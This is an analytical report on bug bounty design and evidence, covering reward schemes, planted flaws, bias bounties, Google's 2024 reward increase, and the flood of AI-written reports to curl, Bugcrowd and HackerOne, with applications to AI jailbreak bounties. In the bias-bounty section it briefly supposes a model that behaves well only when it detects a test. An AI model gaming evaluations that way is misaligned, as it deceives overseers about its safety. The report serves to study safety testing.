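A company that offers a fixed reward has to guess how much will attract searchers. In *How to Buy Better Testing*, Schechter (2002) proposed that the reward should instead rise until somebody claims it. For example, it might start at $5,000 and grow by $1,000 a day. A researcher who finds a flaw when the reward is $8,000 could wait for more, but a rival might report it first. With enough competition, the price at which someone reports a flaw roughly reflects the cost of finding one. Customers could then compare products by how high the reward had climbed without a claim.

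Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this arrangement is a kind of auction and used auction theory to improve its design. For instance, a researcher with no serious rivals has an incentive to wait, so the company should want many bidders.

*A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compares such schemes with other ways of trading information about flaws. In one, brokers buy flaws from researchers and sell the information to subscribers. In another, investors trade contracts that pay out if a serious flaw in a product comes to light before a certain date, so the price reflects how secure they think the product is. Premiums for insurance against attacks can also reflect security, because a careful insurer will charge the makers or users of insecure products more. These markets can produce information about security that an ordinary bounty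 does not, since a fixed reward is a poor measure of how hard the next flaw would be to find.

Brokers may profit from letting information leak. Gal-Or and colleagues cite work by Kannan and Telang showing that an unregulated market of this kind can leave society worse off than a public body that coordinates disclosure would.

For AI, the weakest assumption behind Schechter's rising reward is that each payment removes a flaw and makes the next one harder to find. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave dozens of similar ones. Researchers could then claim the reward soon after each time it restarts, and the developer would have to decide every time whether the jailbreak was new. Contracts on future flaws depend on everyone agreeing whether the specified event has happened. "Someone jailbroke the model" is too vague for that, though a fixed set of questions like OpenAI's would help.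 Outsiders would also learn very little from the price if the developer kept successful claims secret.

### Researchers racing against attackers

Gal-Or and colleagues added malicious hackers to the theory. In their model, a company chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Three groups then search for flaws. Expert researchers can find either kind, non-experts can find only minor ones, and malicious hackers look only for severe ones, which are worth money to them. Whoever finds a severe flaw first gets the benefit. A larger bounty makes the experts work harder, so a hacker is less likely to find a severe flaw first.

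The most profitable bounty for a severe flaw rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the company would lose in an attack. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation the researcher gains from the find, so public credit can replace some of the cash. It also rises with the attackers' expected gain, because researchers then have to compete with more determined rivals.

The model also puts the optimal size of a private program at about five invited experts when there are ten attackers, and about 50 when there are 100. As in *Crowdsearch*, each member of a bigger group has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work hard. The ratio depends on the model's equations, and a developer has no good way to count its attackers, so the result is best taken as a warning that more invitations may not help.

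In the basic model, which leaves out the cost of reading reports, a bounty always increases profit if the company finds it worthwhile to offer one. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds this cost, along with barriers that platforms use to discourage bad reports, such as deposits or a demand for a working demonstration. The barriers reduce the number of reports, but they also drive away experts and do nothing to stop attackers. In the main numerical example, they cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. This raises the company's expected costs by 9% when reading reports is free. When reading them is moderately expensive, the savings almost cancel out the extra damage from attacks. Barriers help the company only if reading reports is even more expensive and the company does not adjust its bounty.

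The model also predicts that a company with a bounty will release its product earlier, because outsiders can find some of the remaining flaws afterwards. This result is more worrying for AI safety, but Gal-Or and colleagues stress that companies may not release earlier in practice, especially if they are slow to check reports and fix flaws. A developer can also avoid the problem by running its bounty before release, as Anthropic did for a new safeguard system in 2024.

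The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that the race ends when someone finds the flaw. In the economic model, an attack alerts the company, which then fixes the flaw. But if someone gets weapon instructions from a chatbot, the company may not notice, and others can keep using the same jailbreak. A researcher's report may also lead to only a partial fix. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot fix copies people already have.

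The bounty formula covers only the company's own losses, including lost customers and fines. If a chatbot helped someone start an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on other people. A bounty that maximizes the developer's profit could therefore be far smaller than would be best for the public, which strengthens the case for outside funding of the kind Brundage and colleagues raised in 2018.

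### Planting known flaws

A company can also give people a reason to search by planting a flaw and paying whoever finds it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, work out when this is worthwhile. They assume that each person either searches for every flaw or doesn't search at all, and that the company has a limited budget for the prizes it promises.

In the invented contest with ten searchers, suppose the developer takes $5,000 from the $25,000 prize and offers it for a planted flaw that everyone who searches will find. Each searcher has a one-in-ten chance of getting the $5,000 and still has a 6.5% chance of winning the remaining $20,000. Expected pay rises from about $16 to $18 an hour. The developer still promises only $25,000 in total, but its expected payout rises from about $16,300 to $18,000, because it now pays out $5,000 even when nobody finds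 the real flaw.

The paper's example has two researchers and a possible flaw worth 2 units to the company if found. The flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and if it exists, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. With a prize budget of 0.5 units, planting a flaw raises each researcher's chance of taking part from 12% to 22% and increases the company's net benefit by about a quarter. Above a budget of about 0.94 units, planting adds nothing, because the company can already afford to attract as much searching as it wants. One planted flaw is enough, because the flaw that is easiest to find gives researchers the most encouragement per dollar.

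Planted flaws can also show whether participants are actually searching, which would help explain low totals, such as the six rewards that OpenAI's safety program had reportedly paid by June 2026. Suppose a developer plants a flaw that a competent tester should find in a day. If 35 of 40 approved participants report it and nobody reports a real flaw, that is mildly reassuring. If only three report it, the lack of real findings is very weak evidence that the model is safe. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that companies could also save time on triage by prioritizing reports from people who have found a planted flaw.

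The easiest flaw to find is the best one to plant for attracting people, but finding it shows only that they took part. To learn how thoroughly they searched, a company needs to plant flaws about as hard to find as real ones. An easy flaw may also attract people who collect the prize and stop searching. The economic model rules this out by assuming that everyone who searches also looks for the real flaws.

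Participants also need protection, because a company could dismiss a real flaw as a planted one to pay less for it. One solution is for the company to publish a cryptographic commitment before the program begins. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment keeps the planted flaw secret until the company opens it to prove what it planted. A notary could do the same job.

With AI, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the company can choose how difficult the planted flaw will be to find. A programmer can insert a bug in a few lines of code, but training a weakness into a language model may have side effects that are hard to predict. Planting a flaw in a safety classifier is easier. The publisher of detective novels, for instance, could leave one harmless title off the list of novels whose endings its classifier protects. Finding that gap would show that a tester had checked the list carefully,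 but not that the tester could defeat the classifier on the other titles.

### Letting data decide what counts

All these schemes need someone to decide whether a finding is valid. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a bounty in which a computer can make that decision for one kind of flaw, avoidable errors on a particular group of people or cases. Each submission must include a rule that picks out the group and a replacement model that makes fewer errors on it. The computer tests both on held-out data, examples with known answers that the company has kept from participants.

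In a student trial using US census data, one team submitted men, who made up 52.4% of the data, as its group. The existing model was wrong for 28.7% of them, and the team's replacement was wrong for 17.3%. Multiplying the group's share by the improvement gives a gain of 5.9 percentage points, and the error rate for the whole population fell accordingly, from 28.0% to 22.0%. Under the full scheme, the computer accepts a submission if this gain is above a set threshold. It then uses the replacement for members of the group and keeps the old model for everyone else. If a later change makes things worse for an earlier group, the computer restores a version that worked better for that group.

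The bounty hunter must supply a replacement model to prove that improvement is possible, though this may seem a lot to ask. Without this requirement, someone could claim a reward for showing that a face-recognition system does badly on blurred photographs, which perhaps no system could read. The held-out data protect the company against people who pick a few unlucky examples and present them as a pattern.

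The company can also limit its costs in advance by paying in proportion to the gain. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least a minimum amount, and the rate cannot fall below zero, so the payments must eventually stop. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes the method as guaranteed to reach the best possible model. The original guarantee is weaker, because the process can also end when participants find no further improvements, which may only mean that they have run out of ideas.

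Proportional payment favors large groups, which is a serious drawback for a bounty meant to find bias. The student team's first two submissions, covering men and women, accounted for about 97% of its total improvement. Its last accepted submission cut the error rate from 56% to 32%, but for a group that made up only 0.09% of the data. If the first submission had earned $10,000, the last would have earned less than $40. A company that cares about small minorities would have to pay extra for findings about them.

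The trial involved 83 students in 36 teams, and the most successful teams combined their own ideas with automated searches. It did not use the scheme's full protections against lucky results, so some of the smallest gains may not be real. With those protections, judging 10,000 submissions and reliably catching any that would lower the overall error rate by five percentage points would require about 6.7 million held-out examples, according to the published formula. The largest census dataset in the paper's experiments had fewer than 200,000 examples. The formula covers the worst case, so a real program might need fewer.

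For AI chatbots, the assumption most likely to fail is that the held-out examples have known right answers and resemble the cases that arise in use. That may be reasonable for a model that predicts incomes, but it fails for jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs and an expert may have to judge whether the answer is dangerous. It also fails for slow harms, such as a chatbot gradually isolating a lonely user. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is an even harder case, because it might pass on the held-out examples by recognizing them as a test.

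A developer could improve a jailbreak bounty by letting participants practice on some forbidden questions and keeping others back for judging. A technique that worked on both sets would be more likely to be a universal jailbreak, though someone would still have to read the answers.

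## What payment records from software bounties show

Economic theory predicts that higher rewards will attract more searching, but not how much more. The best evidence comes from software companies, some of which have more than a decade of records showing which bugs they paid for and how much they paid. Researchers summarize the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If doubling the reward brings in 20% more bugs, the elasticity is 0.2, and if it triples the number of bugs, a rise of 200%, the elasticity is 2.

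The two main estimates for bugs of all kinds are close to 0.2, which suggests that money has a weak effect. One comes from a study of Google that also found a much stronger effect on the most valuable bugs, though its sample of those was small.

### Google's reward increase of July 2024

Google runs separate bounties for different groups of products. In July 2024, the bounty for sites such as google.com and YouTube raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Its rewards had barely changed since 2013. The increases were largest for the top tier of targets, where a flaw could have global impact. Wang and colleagues used this change to measure how security researchers respond to higher rewards.

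The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, it uses 367 bugs from two Google programs whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. Google's engineers had classified every bug as a security flaw. The count excludes duplicates and bugs from special grants and live events, many of which are only for top researchers. Most reports to Google lead to no bug, which the study doesn't count, so it can't show whether higher rewards also brought in more bad reports.

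The simplest test compares the average number of bugs received per month before and after the reward increase, but the difference may reflect growth that was already under way. If a program received one more bug each month than the month before for two years, without changing its rewards, its monthly average for the last six months would still be 12 bugs higher than for the first 18.

A regression discontinuity design accounts for steady growth. The researchers fit one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onward, then measure the gap between the two lines in July. In the invented program, the gap would be zero. But a serious bug can take months to find, so the response to a higher reward may be too gradual to show up as a jump. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the line became steeper after the increase.

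The average rose about 37%, from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, while the comparison programs grew by 11%. The rise is statistically significant, but the estimated gap between the lines, 10 extra bugs a month, is not (95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more). The line did not become significantly steeper either. With only six months of data after the change, these tests could easily miss a real effect on the total.

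The results are clearer for valuable bugs. The table shows the total and three overlapping groups, based on the severity of the attack, the tier of the target, and whether Google's reviewers labeled the report "high merit", meaning exceptionally good. The monthly figures for the top tier are estimates calculated from the published shares.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
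|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The high-merit figure is easy to check by hand. The number of high-merit bugs per month rose by 3.17 from a base of 1.5, or by 211%. The average payment for such a bug rose from $5,064 to $13,017, or by 157%. Dividing 211 by 157 gives 1.34.

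The intervals are wide because these bugs are rare. Before the increase, Google received about one top-tier bug every three months. If it had received two, with the same payments, the elasticity would have been about 3 instead of 7. We can reasonably conclude that top-tier bugs became much more common, but not that a 10% raise would bring in 72% more of them. The discontinuity test also showed a significant jump of about 2.3 top-tier bugs a month. The jump in high-merit bugs narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

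### Other explanations for the rise

When Google raised its rewards, it also began multiplying a reward by 1.5 if the report was of exceptional quality, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Some of the increase in high-merit bugs may therefore reflect better reports on bugs that people would have found anyway. That would still be useful to Google and would support a bonus for report quality. But the high-merit label also depends on the judgment of reviewers who knew that the rewards had changed. A bug's tier leaves less room for judgment because it depends on which site has the flaw.

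In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate bounty, which brought its own publicity. Wang and colleagues included cloud bugs in their main count. When they excluded those bugs, the rise in the total disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased significantly. They suggest that a large grant to top researchers in December may also have held down the total.

Other Google programs were raising their rewards around the same time. The mobile program increased some rewards tenfold in April 2024, as Google announced on its site for bug hunters. Chrome's program raised its top reward to $250,000 later that year, according to TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000*. These changes could have drawn people away from the program in the study or attracted more attention to all of Google's bounties.

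In the follow-up data, the total number of bugs kept growing into 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year. One explanation Wang and colleagues offer is that researchers had already found many of the easier ones in late 2024. If so, the high elasticities partly reflect a one-time clearing of bugs that had existed for years, and a second increase in rewards might achieve less.

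All six authors list Google as an affiliation, and one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, helped announce the new rewards. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check the counts or labels. However, the paper reports the tests that found no significant effect, and excluding grants and events probably made the effect look smaller. It is still the best study of bounty prices because it follows one program through a large, sudden change.

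### Who responded to the higher rewards

The increase came partly from veterans, people who had reported to the program before July 2024. They found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, apparently by changing what they looked for. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google sites, fell by about half. The published figures imply a drop from roughly ten such bugs a month to seven, even though Google had also raised many Tier 2 rewards. As the multitask theory predicts, Google seems to have gained serious bugs while losing some less serious ones.

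Newcomers also contributed. The number of people who sent in a first report each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found unusually many bugs in their first six months. None of this group had moved over from the comparison programs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that most researchers are "incidental" and report a bug because they happened to come across it or enjoy the hobby, so a larger reward makes little difference to them. A few are "professional" and choose their targets partly by how much each one pays. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, which used earlier records, Walshe and Simpson found that the 100 highest-ranked users of HackerOne had submitted more than half of all the vulnerabilities reported there.

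Some of Google's productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounty programs. If so, those programs lost some of what Google gained, and raising rewards across the whole industry would produce a smaller response than Google saw.

### Do programs that pay more receive more reports?

Before the Google study, researchers mostly compared programs that paid different amounts. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounty payments for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties. Google received more than twice as many paid reports even though it paid only about $1,160 per bounty, compared with about $3,000 at Mozilla.

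One possible reason is that Chrome offered a small chance of a very large reward, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. But the browsers also differed in their design and the kinds of flaw they had, and comparing two programs cannot separate these causes. In both programs, most people who received a reward received only one.

*An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) used public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform where people could report flaws in almost any organization's website. Among the 99 organizations with public programs on HackerOne, those that paid more tended to receive more reports. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, programs that paid nothing still received many reports, partly because reports improve a researcher's standing.

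Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs in the winter of 2018–19 and found a much weaker link between bounties and the number of reports. Differences in the average bounty accounted for only about 5% of the variation in reports. They did not adjust for the size of a company's systems or the age of its program, so a large company with modest rewards could receive more reports than a small company with larger ones.

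Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, had better data, because Ng worked at HackerOne. They used the company's monthly records from August 2014 to January 2020, which covered more than 50,000 valid reports to public and private programs. For a typical program, they estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the average bounty was between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a program received four valid reports a month, so doubling its average bounty would bring in about one more every two months. They concluded that companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty program, though HackerOne has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs these programs.

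### Why the estimates of price response differ

Sridhar and Ng's figure covers all valid reports. The comparable figure for Google is 0.21, just above their range, so the large gap between their figure and Google's 7.24 comes mostly from which bugs are counted. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care little about price and that the best researchers care more, which the Google data also suggest.

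The HackerOne estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they could not control for severity. Severe bugs are rarer and earn more, so a month in which a program receives two severe bugs can have a higher average bounty than a month in which it receives ten minor ones, even if the company never changed its prices. It would then look as if paying more had reduced the number of reports. Sridhar and Ng corrected statistically for the speed of fixes and the launch of rival programs, but they did not correct the bounty itself in the same way.

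Google's elasticities have a similar weakness because they also use average payments instead of posted rewards. The average payment in the comparison programs rose by 76% while their posted rewards stayed the same. Payouts from one of them, the abuse program, rose by 40% in 2024 (Google, 2025). In the main program, the average payment for a severe bug more than tripled, probably in part because more of those bugs were in the top tier. This makes the price increase look larger than it was for any given bug, so the elasticity of 0.24 for severe bugs may be too low.

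Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that among 35 public HackerOne programs, those with higher average bounties received more reports. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers compared each program only with itself over time. This is weak evidence against an effect of bounty size, because they treated each program's average bounty as constant.

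For a developer setting a reward, it is more useful to know how the few people who can find the worst flaws respond to money than to know the average response. The evidence suggests that these people respond to money, but no study has measured the effect precisely.

### Diminishing returns within a program

Programs tend to receive many reports at first and fewer later. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the rate of discovery falls in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a program would receive about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first. The decline slows over time. A program would receive about half as many reports in its second year as in its first, but about 80% as many in its third as in its second.

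Using data from six programs, Walshe and Simpson describe the rate as fairly constant after the initial rush. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the curve is nearly flat after a few years. Sridhar and Ng also found a decline as programs age, and suggest that a company can reduce it by giving researchers new code to test.

A decline in reports may be a sign that a product is becoming safer, as Zhao and colleagues thought, but it may also mean that hunters have left. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports on average for each new program launched in a given month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of this kind in their larger dataset, which included private programs, so the evidence for competition between programs is mixed.

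Recruiting new people may work better than paying the same people to continue. In Maillart and colleagues' data, programs with twice as many researchers turned up about 2.1 times as many bugs, while each researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program fell quickly. They attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, which let one person see what another misses. The 2.1 figure probably overstates the benefit of recruiting, because programs with more bugs to find also attract more researchers.

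### Are bounties cheaper than hired staff?

Finifter and colleagues calculated that bounty programs cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. Network Computing reported that they compared this with about $500 a day for a developer on a browser security team, based on a $100,000 salary plus 50% in other costs. For roughly the price of one employee, each program produced about a quarter of the patched vulnerabilities listed in its browser's security advisories. According to SecurityWeek, they concluded that bounties were at least twice as cost-effective as hiring security researchers.

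Walshe and Simpson put the average cost of a program at about $84,000 a year, for 156 valid reports. They estimated that an extra software engineer in London would cost about $65,000 in the first year, including recruitment, so the average program cost more than one engineer but less than two. The comparison depends heavily on whom the company would otherwise hire. The same program would cost little more than half as much as the $150,000 American developer in the earlier study.

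Whether a bounty program is better value than hiring engineers depends partly on what each would find. Walshe and Simpson point out that they had no measure of how many flaws an engineer finds or prevents in a year. As Sridhar and Ng note, Walshe and Simpson's cost figures for bounty programs also leave out platform subscriptions, the salaries of the people who manage the program and the time spent sorting through bad reports. Employees can also fix flaws, which bounty hunters usually cannot do.

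A company also gains little by paying for a flaw that its own staff were about to fix. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi and colleagues (2023) studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and recommend that companies give outsiders stronger incentives to look for the kinds of flaw attackers are likely to exploit. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the valuable bugs Google paid for differ from those its engineers would have found anyway.

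All these comparisons use the average cost of a whole program, but a company considering raising its rewards needs to know the cost of the additional bugs. Google's figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the monthly number of bugs by the average payment gives about $53,000 a month before the increase and $202,000 after it. Google was spending about $148,000 more each month for about 13 more bugs, or about $11,500 for each additional bug, compared with about $1,500 per bug before the increase.

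The bill rose so steeply because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received at the old prices. Over a year, the extra spending would come to about $1.8 million, enough to hire several security engineers. The increase may still have been worthwhile, since the additional bugs included about three a month in the top tier, and one serious breach could cost Google far more than that. But even if bounties are cheaper than staff, as is usually claimed, larger bounties may not be.

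### Which findings should carry over to AI models

The findings about how researchers behave are the most likely to carry over to AI models. Skilled researchers can choose between targets whether they test websites or chatbots, so a developer that pays more for one kind of AI flaw should expect some of them to ignore other kinds. A few people will probably find most of the serious flaws. Interest will likely peak when a program or a new model launches, and new testers will likely find flaws that earlier ones missed.

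In 2025, Google added AI products to the scope of its abuse program. In its records, the two comparison programs then received more high-merit bugs, most of them in those AI products. This is direct but weak evidence that a wider scope can attract good reports without a large increase in rewards. Hunters were also starting to use better AI tools that year, which may explain some of the increase.

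The elasticities are a poor guide to jailbreak prizes. When OpenAI doubled the reward in its Bio Bounty to $50,000, it was paying for one rare success rather than a steady flow of bugs. OpenAI cannot use an elasticity of 1.34 for high-merit reports to work out how much the larger prize improves its chance of learning about a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also has to approve participants, so talented newcomers cannot just start submitting reports, as some of Google's most productive ones did. Private programs do have the advantage of fewer invalid reports. Public ones receive about ten times as many, according to Sridhar and Ng.

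Estimating an elasticity also requires an agreed way to count findings. Google treats two bugs as duplicates if they come from the same underlying problem, and a fix usually removes that problem. If ten people make the detective publisher's chatbot name the murderer, each with a slightly different prompt, the publisher could count ten findings or one. A falling number of reports would be hard to interpret too, because a new model can bring back old weaknesses or introduce new ones.

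Reproducibility affects the count too. An attack that succeeds less often than the developer requires can still pass a short test by chance. If a higher reward encourages people to submit many such attacks, the developer will accept more findings even if nobody has found a flaw that meets its standard, and part of the measured response to the reward will be due to chance.

The strongest result in the Google study also depends on a ranking of targets that Google set in advance. Even in software, payment is only loosely linked to severity. Walshe and Simpson found payments from $200 to $200,000 for flaws rated critical. An AI developer could rank kinds of harm, placing help for a weapon maker above a rude reply, but it would still have to judge how much a particular answer helps. If its reviewers became more generous after a reward increase, the records would show more serious flaws whether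 or not people had found any.

The records before 2025 also come from a market in which skilled people's time was the main limit on the search for bugs. Hunters can now use AI agents to search, and they can run more of them when the prize is larger. Higher rewards may therefore draw a larger response than they did in 2024, but they may also draw more worthless machine-written reports.

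## How AI-written reports strained software bounties

A convincing bug report used to take hours to write, so people who had found nothing rarely sent one. By 2025, anyone could get a chatbot to write a plausible report in minutes, with a suggested patch, but an engineer still had to work out whether the flaw existed. Software bounties therefore show what happens to a bounty program when reports become much easier to submit but not to check.

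Suppose a report has a 1% chance of earning $250. Its expected value is $2.50, which doesn't justify an hour of a person's work but easily justifies ten cents of computing. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report, the company spends about $10,000 on checking for every $250 it pays out. Bugcrowd calls sending such reports "sloptimism", after "slop", slang for worthless AI-made text. It argues that the same change in costs is straining courts and academic journals.

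### The end of curl's bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and televisions. A small team maintains it. Its bounty began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

In August 2025, curl (2025) described "a rather intense flood of rubbish" on its mailing list. The following January, seven reports arrived within 16 hours and none identified a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. In a notice that TechRadar quotes, curl's developers said the rewards tempted people to invent flaws.

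Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" by late February. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub, so some people may not have known where to send reports. In March, curl returned to HackerOne but still paid no bounties, which made it easier to judge the effect of ending payments. The worthless reports did not return. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, a share at or slightly above that of 2024.

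Ending the payments probably helped, since Bugcrowd, which runs many paid programs, received a flood of worthless reports that same March. But AI tools were also improving, and curl's decision cannot explain the whole trend, because developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing it too.

People also kept reporting real flaws to curl without being paid, which fits the earlier evidence that many hunters care little about how much a bounty pays. Finding flaws in famous software advertises AI companies' products, which gives those companies their own reason to search.

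### Other programs tighten their rules

Bugcrowd's triage queue grew by 334% in three weeks in March 2026, almost entirely because of low-quality reports. The company began suspending accounts for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row and permanently banning people who mass-produced submissions. In May, it added identity checks for the bounties it manages and limited how many reports a low-performing account could have waiting. Bugcrowd had found people using several accounts to get around its bans. Some were also trying to use its reviewers' feedback to train the AI tools that were flooding it with reports.

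The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. GitHub kept its bounty open but began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and rewarding some low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money.

In July, GitHub (2026) went further and split its bounty into a public program, which pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, and an invite-only one, which pays at least $30,000. The public reward had been at least $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To earn an invitation, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports to establish one.

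Google's bounty for its open-source software was one of the two comparison programs in Wang and colleagues' study. In March 2026, the program began requiring "higher-quality proof", according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). But on October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program, explaining that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The program still accepts reports of flaws in its supply chain, the process of building and delivering software, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

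### Too many false reports, or too many true ones

News coverage often confuses two problems, low-quality AI-generated reports and a lack of capacity to fix real flaws. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in widely used software, stopped taking submissions in 2026. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributed this to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, which suggests that the reports were poor. But HackerOne's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, cited the balance between finding flaws and having the capacity to fix them. The pause left Node.js, a volunteer project that relied on the fund, unable to pay for reports.

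HackerOne's figures show both problems. Its co-founder, Alex Rice (2026), writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, while the valid share stayed at about 25%. Rice takes the steady share as a sign that the increase is not mostly noise. But it implies about 15,000 more invalid reports a month, as well as about 5,000 more valid ones, and companies fixed only 19% more flaws than a year earlier. HackerOne sells help with validating reports, so it benefits from this diagnosis, but curl's experience supports it.

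By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and most were good. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost entire days verifying claims, writing patches, working out when each flaw first appeared and drafting public warnings. curl closed its reporting channel for July to let its maintainers rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. This lets anyone help assess and fix them, but attackers can also read about them sooner.

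To solve this second problem, the project needs more people to write fixes. Better filters can't help because the reports are true, and a bigger bounty for finding flaws would only lengthen the queue. The Internet Bug Bounty had paid out 80% of its money for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, and HackerOne now wants to change that split.

### AI agents as bounty hunters

Wordfence, a security company that pays for flaws found in software for WordPress websites, asks bug hunters whether AI helped with their research. The share who said yes rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by the following spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

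AI can help a skilled hunter find many more flaws. In Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Bugcrowd's head of operations describes hunters who find one way around a company's access controls, then use AI to look for the same weakness across its other sites. Flaws that once took years to emerge can now emerge within days.

AI tools are less reliable at judging whether a bug matters. In May 2026, curl received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that a later scan produced 45 findings, of which the team considered five to be vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, and only one completely wrong. The tools were finding real flaws, but experts still had to determine which were dangerous.

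Some AI-assisted reports were valid. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A program that banned AI-assisted reports might never have received this one. Bugcrowd and GitHub welcome AI use as long as a person checks the result.

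### Who gets shut out

The responses so far exclude different people, and the evidence on how well they work is thin.

| Response | Example | Whom it may exclude | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending rewards | curl | People who need the income | Worthless reports faded, but valid ones increased |
| Required proof | Google's open-source program | People who can spot a flaw but not exploit it | Google still froze most of the program |
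| Reputation threshold | GitHub's public program | Newcomers | Unclear |
| Identity checks | Bugcrowd | People who need to stay anonymous | Unclear |
| Invitation only | GitHub's higher tier | Experts who rarely hunt for bounties | Unclear |
| AI triage | HackerOne | People whose valid reports look unusual | HackerOne credits it with keeping up with submissions, but more flaws remain unfixed |

Reputation rules can exclude good newcomers who are unlucky. If a quarter of a newcomer's reports are valid, which is HackerOne's average, there is a 32% chance that the first four are all invalid. Bugcrowd's limit of ten invalid reports in a row is less likely to exclude such a person. Their next ten reports have about a 6% chance of all being invalid, compared with 90% for someone whose reports are valid only 1% of the time.

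A small deposit could separate these two people more cheaply. Suppose each sender pays $5 and loses it if the report is invalid. The person with a 1% chance of earning $250 now expects to lose about $2.50 per report, while the person with a 25% chance still expects to gain almost $59. None of the programs in the table announced a deposit with these changes. With a deposit, the company would profit slightly from each rejection, so researchers would have to trust its judgment. Oyama and colleagues' model also predicts that such barriers drive away experts.

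Demanding more proof creates a different problem, because bounty rules have traditionally told hunters to stop at the first sign of a flaw so that they don't reach customers' data. Sophos now thinks hunters should demonstrate more of the attack, after its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce an alarming report that was entirely made up. The company suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to go further, which again favors people with a track record.

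Polished writing is also a weaker sign of effort than it used to be. In 2024, Google's main program began paying extra for reports of exceptional quality. Google's Chrome and Android programs now prefer short reports with little more than what reviewers need to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs.

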